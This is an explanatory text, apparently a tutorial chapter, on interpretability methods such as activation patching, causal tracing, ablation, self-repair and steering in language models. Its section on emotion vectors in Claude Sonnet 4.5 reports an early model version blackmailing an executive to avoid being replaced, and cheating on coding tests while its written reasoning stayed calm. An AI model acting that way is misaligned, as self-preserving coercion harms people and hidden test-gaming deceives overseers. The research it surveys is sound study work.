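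So far, the patches have copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, which tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the answer. Researchers call this denoising. They can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run, which they call noising, to test whether the activations being replaced are necessary for the answer. Despite the names, neither method requires random noise.

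The AND and OR circuits from earlier show why it's worth doing both. Let A and B equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let C be the output:

| Patch | Values of A and B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean run | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None, corrupted run | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 1, 0 | 0 (no effect) | 1 (restored) |
| Damage A in the clean run | 0, 1 | 0 (broken) | 1 (no effect) |

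By symmetry, patching B gives the same results, so each direction finds the inputs that the other misses. Patching C itself works in both directions.

A successful restoration identifies a point that the signal passes through, but much of the circuit may come before that point. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone fully restores the answer, because its stored value already reflects everything the earlier parts did in the clean run. A researcher who ran only this test might conclude that the neuron is the whole circuit, but damaging the clean run would show that the head and both word embeddings are also necessary.

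### Where GPT-2 recalls a fact

The best-known use of patching is a study of factual recall, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues used a version they called causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should predict "Seattle". They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. They then restored the clean residual stream at one layer and position at a time.

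Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. This effect was the new finding. Restoring the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, but that was expected because the model is about to answer there.

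Next they restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They then restored the residual stream while holding the MLPs at that position in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring the higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding attention in its corrupted state produced no such contrast. This suggests that the early layers' contribution has to pass through the middle MLPs.

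Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs take in the subject and add remembered facts about it to the stream, and that attention later copies the facts to the end of the prompt. To test this they edited the model's weights with a method called ROME. It treats an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. If $k$ is the key for "Space Needle" and $v$ is a value that makes the model answer "Paris", the new matrix is

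$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### How the method changes the map

Meng and colleagues' causal-tracing result depended on several choices. They corrupted prompts with noise, measured the probability of the right answer, and restored several neighbouring layers together when they mapped the MLPs. Zhang and Nanda varied all three of these choices.

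They first compared ways of corrupting the prompt. On 145 pairs of facts, noise again produced a clear peak in GPT-2 XL's MLPs, around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak hardly stood out. It was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since replacement gave a sharper one for some arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J.

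The choice of metric affected which tokens seemed most important. With replaced subjects, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the same change of metric lowered the ratio from 1.74 to 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect under logit difference.

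Restoring a window of three, five or ten MLPs gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers separately. The layers may do something together that none of them does alone. But a wide window also keeps corrupted information out of every layer inside it, which a single-layer patch doesn't do. Either way, the peak measures the effect of restoring the whole window, and the single-layer peak was fairly weak.

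These results show that the sharp peak depended heavily on the method, though the middle MLPs may still have a special role in recalling facts.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise causes trouble because it produces embeddings that never occurred in training, so the model's later layers receive inputs outside their normal range. They found some evidence for this in the GPT-2 small heads that copy a name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers exchanged the two names' roles, the heads attended to the other name in the same way. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads, which normally direct the copying heads, recovered the whole effect after a name replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

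So noise removed the information and also disrupted the mechanism that uses it. A patch that restores the right information may then fail because that mechanism is still disrupted. In another task, where the model has to complete a date with a later year, patching identified mostly different heads under noise than under replacement.

Probability has a different weakness. It can't go below zero, whereas a logit difference has no lower limit. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the correct name. In the corrupted runs, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could reduce that average by at most 0.03. As a result, one of the two known harmful heads went undetected.

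The same change in logit difference can also produce a large or small change in probability, depending on where it starts. If there are only two possible answers, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the right one from 27% to 73% when the difference starts at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% when it starts at 4. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible, using logit difference, and patching single layers before trying windows of several layers.

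### Locating a fact and editing it

ROME successfully edited facts at layers suggested by causal tracing, which seemed to support the tracing method. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested fact by fact whether tracing results predict where editing works. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects.

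*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and edited each fact at several layers. It scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME on this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect increased this to only 94.8%.

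ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing may have had little left to explain in that case. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left plenty of variance for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect added at most about 3 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, the task most like tracing itself.

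The place where tracing locates a fact is not necessarily the best place to change it. A successful edit also can't by itself confirm a claim about the fact's location, because an edit somewhere else might have worked just as well.

The tracing measurements still stand. Restoring certain states does bring back the answer, which is evidence that those states carry information about the fact. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer may override what several others contributed. They also credit causal tracing with pointing to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

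### Following a signal along one path

Copying an activation from one run into another affects every later component that reads it. Suppose replacing the output of head A changes the answer. A may affect the answer directly, or through a later head B that reads A's output. Ordinary patching of A can't distinguish these cases, so path patching changes only the input that one chosen receiver gets from A and leaves A's other connections alone.

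The procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that identified the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted inputs and store both sets of activations.
2. Run the clean input with A set to its corrupted value and every other head held at its clean value. The MLPs recompute as usual. Record what B would have computed if it had been free to respond.
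3. Run the clean input once more, changing only B, which takes the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route from A to B through a third head. To measure A's direct effect on the answer, the researcher uses the final residual stream as the receiver in place of B. If replacing A's output everywhere lowers the logit difference by 3, and replacing it only on the direct path lowers it by 1, then roughly 2 of that drop must depend on later heads. The figures needn't add up exactly, because the network isn't linear.

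Meng and colleagues applied the same idea when they held the MLPs in their corrupted state. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned it into a general way to state and test claims about location. A researcher can specify a set of paths instead of naming a few important components. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that the set can contain any number of paths.

Testing every pair of heads in different layers takes many experiments. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes about 9,500 such pairs, and testing token positions separately adds more.

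### Estimating many patches at once

Testing each activation in its own run takes far more runs in larger models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Nanda proposed attribution patching as a shortcut. Let $a$ be an activation and $M$ the metric, such as the logit difference. The gradient $\nabla_a M$ contains, for each number in $a$, the rate at which $M$ changes when that number changes slightly. The estimated effect of copying the clean activation into the corrupted run is

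$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

If one number differs by 2 between the runs and its gradient is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the estimate, which is the sum of all such contributions. A single backward pass computes all the gradients, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass give estimates for every activation in the network. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching the attention heads of GPT-2 XL one by one on a 100-token prompt.

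The formula is a first-order approximation, so it assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to the end. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, it worked well for the outputs of single heads and for most layers, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch makes a large change.

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One occurs when attention is saturated. Suppose a head's attention to a word is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and a patch moves $s$ from 6 to −6. The attention falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient gives an estimated fall of only 0.03. The fix is to recompute the attention exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it.

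The approximation can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. To disrupt such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

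Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to a more general source. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation, the largest neglected term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric, so it describes how the slope itself changes along the way. They found that this depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds, and very little on the shape of the patched neuron's own activation function. A correction that used only the neuron's own curvature was worse than none.

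Errors in attribution patching can distort a proposed circuit. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, real patching ranked one head 7th in importance, while attribution patching ranked it 27th and estimated an effect 4.4 times too small. Adding the missing term moved the head up to 12th. For the five most important components on that task, plain attribution patching had an average error of 18%. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 3%. On factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, the same correction only reduced the error from 52% to 41%.

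Researchers therefore use attribution patching to shortlist components, then test those components with activation patching. This removes components that only looked important, but it can't recover important ones that the shortlist left out. To look for those, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and estimate how large an effect they might have missed.

### How stable the located parts are

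Even exact patching effects have to be averaged over a set of inputs, and the average may depend on which inputs are used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on many individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, so a connection with an average effect of 1 would commonly have effects between 0.5 and 1.5 on individual inputs. When the effects were estimated from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

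They then repeated the search for a circuit on 100 random resamples of the same data, using gradient-based methods on three tasks and three models. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. The average was 0.56, about what two circuits of ten connections would score if they shared seven (7/13, or 0.54). Changing the settings could change the circuit even more. In one Llama model, some reasonable-looking combinations of settings produced circuits whose overlap with the most typical circuit in the set was below 0.1. The located components also changed with the amount of noise used to corrupt the input.

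By contrast, *Weight Patching* (2026) located attention heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with two very different metrics and got nearly identical maps. One metric was based on the model's full output, and the other on the similarity of an internal vector to a reference. But the comparison covered only one task and varied the metric without changing the data.

These findings are easier to reconcile if large effects are stable and small ones aren't. A circuit search usually keeps everything above some threshold, so a small change in a borderline score can add or remove a connection, and the overlap measure gives that change the same weight as losing a central connection. In Zhang and Nanda's tests on a small model that completes Python documentation, the list of important heads changed with the corruption method and the metric, but two heads appeared under every combination. Méloux and colleagues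 also suggest that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core. Until someone shows this stability more widely, a head that stands out under several methods and samples is a much safer finding than a circuit's exact boundary.

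## Removing a signal: ablation and what can hide its effect

Patching gives researchers a list of components that may carry a signal. They can test whether the model needs one of these components by ablating it, which means removing its contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual, and measuring how much worse the model does. One way to ablate a component is noising, which copies in an activation from a matched corrupted prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends noising in most situations. But *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) points out that many behaviours have no obvious matched prompt, so researchers also use methods that don't need one.

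### What to put in a component's place

A model can't run with a gap in it, so researchers have to replace the component's output $a(x)$ on input $x$ with something else. There are four common choices:

| Ablation | Replacement for $a(x)$ | Question it answers | Unnatural state it may create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What if the component added nothing? | Later layers may rely on an output that is never near zero |
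| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a(X)]$ | What if it added only its average output? | The average may be a value that no input produces |
| Resample | $a(x')$, with $x'$ a random input | What if it responded to a different input? | A normal value that conflicts with the model's other activations |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(M_a(X), M(X))]$ | How well could the model do without this component's information about the input? | A constant that the component may never produce |

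In the last row, $M(X)$ is the model's normal output, $M_a(X)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which no statement produces. Mean ablation sets it to 3, which also never occurs but is midway between the two values. Resampling sets it to 4 or 2 at random, so half the time the activation stays the same and half the time it takes the value for the opposite answer. Researchers therefore average the results over many samples.

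Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the model. It deletes information about the input, and the researcher wants to measure the effect of that deletion. It may also "spoof" later layers by giving them false information or a combination of activations that did not occur in training. Any replacement that ignores the input is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, so on average it can't do better than the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. If another such method does more damage than optimal ablation, the excess must come from spoofing.

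On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage that the older methods measured for a typical component therefore came from giving the rest of the model misleading input. Optimal ablation can do this too, since a component may have no neutral value.

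Researchers can also remove a single direction from the residual stream. If $x$ is the stream and $d$ is a direction of length 1, then $d^\top x$ is the amount of $d$ in the stream, and projecting it out gives

$$x' = x - (d^\top x)\,d$$

This tests whether later layers depend on the information along $d$, and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ unchanged. It is zero ablation of one number, the activation's component along $d$, so it can create an unusual state if that component is normally far from zero. Adding back $\mu d$, where $\mu$ is the component's average value, turns it into mean ablation.

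A projection can also remove more than the researcher intended, because directions for different concepts often overlap. If the directions for "spider" and "insect" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, projecting out "spider" also reduces the "insect" reading of a pure insect signal from 1 to 0.75. Later layers may also write the direction back into the stream, so the researcher has to repeat the projection at every later layer to keep it out.

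### An audit of single-head ablation

Performance may drop after an ablation because the component performs the function the researcher proposed, because the value that replaced its output disrupted later layers, or because the component supports almost everything the model does. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tried to separate these possibilities in GPT-2 small, first checking whether the code removed a head at all.

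The results of a layer's 12 heads, $z_1, \dots, z_{12}$, sit side by side in one vector $z$, with 64 numbers for each head. The layer multiplies $z$ by an output matrix:

$$W_O z = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

Setting $z_3$ to zero before the multiplication removes only the third head's term. Huang found existing ablation code that instead zeroed a block of 64 numbers after the multiplication. Each of those numbers mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so the code removed an arbitrary slice of the whole layer's output.

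Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The model sees four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the faulty and correct versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty version still produced a complete ranking, and nothing in it indicated a mistake.

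Accuracy could also have hidden an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying questions right and 0% of a set of addition questions. No ablation can lower accuracy below 0%, so every head looks irrelevant to addition. On the copying task, accuracy can fall, but only if an ablation changes which word the model ranks first. Huang instead used the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 on the copying task, or a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the most important heads lowered the log-probability by about 0.41 on average, which would take the probability from 44% to about 29%. The right word could easily still rank first at 29%, and accuracy would then show no effect.

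To select heads, Huang removed each one separately and picked the five with the largest effects on 100 copying examples. A largest-of-144 result will tend to look impressive partly by luck, so Huang measured the same heads again on 100 new examples. The ranking of all the heads was very stable between the two sets (a rank correlation of 0.974). Huang also compared the five with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers:

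| Heads removed, one at a time | Average fall in log-probability on new examples | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

None of the 2,000 control sets matched the effect of the selected five heads. Comparing heads within layers matters because four of the five were in the first two layers, where damage might affect everything that follows. The result shows that these five heads matter more to the copying task than other heads in the same layers.

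The five heads may matter just as much to other tasks. Huang measured this by subtracting each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The average difference for the five was 0.139, and removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27. Of the random sets of heads, 7.8% had a difference at least as large. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is therefore weak. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the same procedure found five heads whose effects did seem specific to copying (p = 0.001).

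Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the effect could be spoofing, and removing heads one at a time misses those with backups.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference. Head B adds 1 when A is working and 3 when A is missing:

| Heads present | A adds | B adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B only | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
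| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing head A or head B alone lowers performance by 1, but removing both lowers it by 4. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that each plays a small part and would miss half of their joint effect. If B fully compensated for the loss of A, removing A alone would have no effect.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that something like this is common. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and measured how far that logit fell. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer might also disrupt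 later ones, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

The difference came from changes in later layers. When the researchers removed one attention layer, another a little further on often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they offset about 70% of the drop in that logit. They appeared even though DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. Researchers had previously suspected that dropout caused such backups.

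Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right answer's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. In the example with two heads, if we use the logit difference in place of the logit, removing A gives $-1 - (-3) = 2$.

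Researchers found self-repair in many later heads, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one word and so excessive on another that removing the head improved the prediction. Multiplying every ablation effect by a fixed factor therefore can't correct for it.

Part of it has nothing to do with other components taking over. Before producing logits, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size, $S$. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so whatever remains counts for more. If no later component responds and the new size is $S'$, then

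$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by $0.3 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough. Zero ablation can cause an especially large change in scale, so they suggest avoiding it or holding the scale at its normal value during the ablation.

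They also traced some self-repair to individual neurons that normally cancel part of the head's effect. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The neurons responsible differed between prompts.

### Is it really repair?

The term "self-repair" suggests that later components start compensating when a signal is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent repair is usually opposition that was already present, as with the neuron that subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the signal completely can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the later component will contribute more afterwards. Under partial removal, a component that switches on should contribute its usual amount until the signal has weakened enough, then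 contribute more, whereas the contribution of a component that always opposes the signal should change in proportion to the signal.

The researchers tested this on four models judging whether statements are true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to different values and described each value $v$ as a dose:

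$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is halfway between the neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of 1 keeps the neuron at its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the other statement.

Any ablation of the neuron corresponds to some dose, though the researcher may not know which. For the neuron that is 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones, zero ablation on a true statement gives a dose of $2 \times 3/(-2) = -3$, far beyond the value for "false". On a false statement it gives +3, which exaggerates the signal that the ablation was meant to remove. Mean ablation gives 0 here, but in real data the midpoint varies between pairs, and some pairs received doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude.

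At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or direction contributed to the verdict. They did this by replacing its activation with the one from the paired statement, under the same ablation. They then fitted a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is what the later component contributes without the signal, and $\gamma$ is its response to the signal. If own is 0 and $\gamma$ is −2, the component contributes −2 normally and 0 when the signal is removed. An ablation study would record a gain of 2, even though neither own nor $\gamma$ changed.

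Of the 81 neurons and directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range of response. Components whose input weights lined up more closely with the signal tended to have steeper slopes, which suggests that the connections exist before any intervention. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads tested showed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

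This is good evidence against a sharp switch that turns on at the same dose for every prompt, but weaker evidence against switching in general, because each point is an average over hundreds of pairs. If a component switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average could still lie close to a line. The extra doses fell between the fitted ones, so they show a smooth response but don't rule out other smooth curves. The main test covered one task and used components selected because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component that is inactive in normal runs and switches on only after an ablation would contradict their explanation, and that they haven't ruled this out elsewhere.

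In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even when nothing is ablated. The reversal grew with the size of the previous layer's contribution. But the GPT-2 family didn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the self-repair that researchers found in GPT-2.

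If a later neuron always cancels 70% of a head's contribution $x$, the head's net effect in the normal model is $0.3x$, and ablation measures it correctly. If a backup instead switches on only after the head is ablated, the head's effect in the normal model is the full $x$, and ablation underestimates it.

### Removing backups together

When researchers suspect redundancy, they can remove the suspected backups along with the original component. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the components were compensating for each other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed the three main heads that copy the name in the John-and-Mary task, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

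To find unidentified backups, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate head twice, once from the normal model and once after removing the main heads. They rank the candidates by how much more effect the second removal has. In the example with heads A and B, removing B does 1 unit of damage while A is present and 3 once A is gone, so B scores 2. A head that matters equally in both cases scores 0. With this method, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the normal model. When the researchers instead began by removing three other heads, matched to the main ones for damage and depth, the figure fell to 40%.

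They also checked whether the heads they found were the ones compensating. After removing the main heads, they held the eight top-ranked candidates at their normal outputs so that they could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied a lot. Across a wider set of mechanisms, the ranking agreed only weakly with a direct measure of how much each head compensates (average rank correlation 0.12). The ranking is therefore more useful for suggesting which heads to remove together than for proving that a list of backups is complete.

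Researchers can also compare removal with restoration. Removing head A from the intact model lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3, while restoring it when both heads are missing raises the difference from 0 to 3. If restoring a component has a much larger effect than removing it, the component probably has a backup.

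## Adding or exchanging a signal: steering and swaps

Ablation shows how a model behaves without a signal, but it gives little evidence of what the signal means. Removing "spider" would spoil the answer to the question about legs, but so would removing anything else the question depends on. Putting in a different signal allows a more specific prediction. Replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer to "6", rather than to "7" or nonsense.

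### Steering

The simplest way to put a signal in is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to an activation $h$ and lets the model carry on from there:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A common way to find $v$ is to record activations on texts with and without the concept, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no concept}]$$

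$v$ captures everything that differs between the two sets of texts, so if most of the texts about spiders are also about fear, it will contain some of both. Researchers can also take $v$ from the weights of a probe or the direction of a single SAE feature.

Researchers usually choose the steering strength, $\alpha$, by trying a range of values and looking for one that changes the behaviour while the text stays coherent. If the steering vector is a difference of averages, $\alpha = 1$ is a natural reference point because it moves the average activation without the concept to the average with it. For an SAE feature, researchers can compare the strength with the highest value the feature reaches on real text.

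One way large values of $\alpha$ can mislead is by weakening everything else in the residual stream. Most models rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a researcher adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to it. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2} \approx 31.6$, so after rescaling, everything the stream already contained reaches the next layer at about a third of its usual strength. This weakening may be part of the reason the model talks about the added concept.

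A large $\alpha$ can also trigger responses that never occur otherwise. Suppose a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a - 5)$, where $a$ is the amount of $v$ in the stream. On ordinary text, $a$ stays between 0 and 3, so the neuron always outputs 0. Steering that raises $a$ from 1 to 9 makes it output 4. The model's weights produce that response, but it plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

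### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example of steering comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, it was active on discussions of the bridge in languages including Japanese, Chinese and Greek, so it wasn't just detecting an English phrase. Anthropic also reported that the model's features responded to images.

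The researchers clamped the feature, which is a form of steering that adjusts its strength at each token. If $f$ is the feature's current amount, $d$ its direction and $c$ the chosen value, then

$$h' = h + (c - f)\,d$$

Setting $c$ to ten times the feature's highest normal value made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also briefly released "Golden Gate Claude", a version with the feature turned up, and its replies kept returning to the bridge.

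This is strong evidence that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge. But the feature doesn't reach ten times its normal maximum on its own. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a related objection to the feature's name, which comes from the examples that activate it most. Most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The feature may have another role at these lower values, which an experiment at ten times the maximum couldn't detect.

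### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A more recent example is *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and extracted a vector for each emotion from these.

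They first checked what the vectors respond to. In a large, varied set of documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. A vector that only detected emotional words might do the same, so they also used sets of prompts that differ only in a number. In one set, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active just before the model's reply.

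Next they tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They made a list of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between pairs. It tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with those vectors while the model read an option also made it more likely to choose it.

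In the best-known experiment, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. The "desperate" vector rose sharply as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

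The opposite effects of the two vectors are a useful control. If steering only disrupted the model, the blackmail rate might change, but there would be no reason for the "desperate" vector to raise it and the "calm" vector to lower it. Random vectors of the same length are a stricter test of whether the effect depends on these particular directions.

The results for "anger" show why steering strength matters. Moderate steering increased blackmail. Under strong steering, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Someone who tested only the higher strength and counted only blackmail might have concluded that anger made the model safer.

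The researchers found a similar pattern in coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt and fell once a cheating solution passed the tests. Adding the vector increased cheating, and adding "calm" reduced it. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, so a reader would have had no warning of the cheating.

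Steering matters here because a label alone is poor evidence of what a signal does. Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar-looking "desperation" features, but only one of them led to blackmail. The study gives good evidence that the "desperate" vector can push the model towards blackmail. It's less clear how much of the original 22% blackmail rate was due to desperation, since steering also adds the signal to runs that may have had little of it. To find out, researchers would have to reduce the vector in runs where the model would otherwise have chosen blackmail.

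### From adding to exchanging

Steering the spider question towards "ant" leaves "spider" in place, so later layers receive both. A swap avoids this by exchanging the amounts of the two concepts. Suppose $s$ and $t$ are the directions for "spider" and "ant", each of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and the activation contains amounts $a = s^\top h$ and $b = t^\top h$. Then

$$h' = h + (b - a)\,s + (a - b)\,t$$

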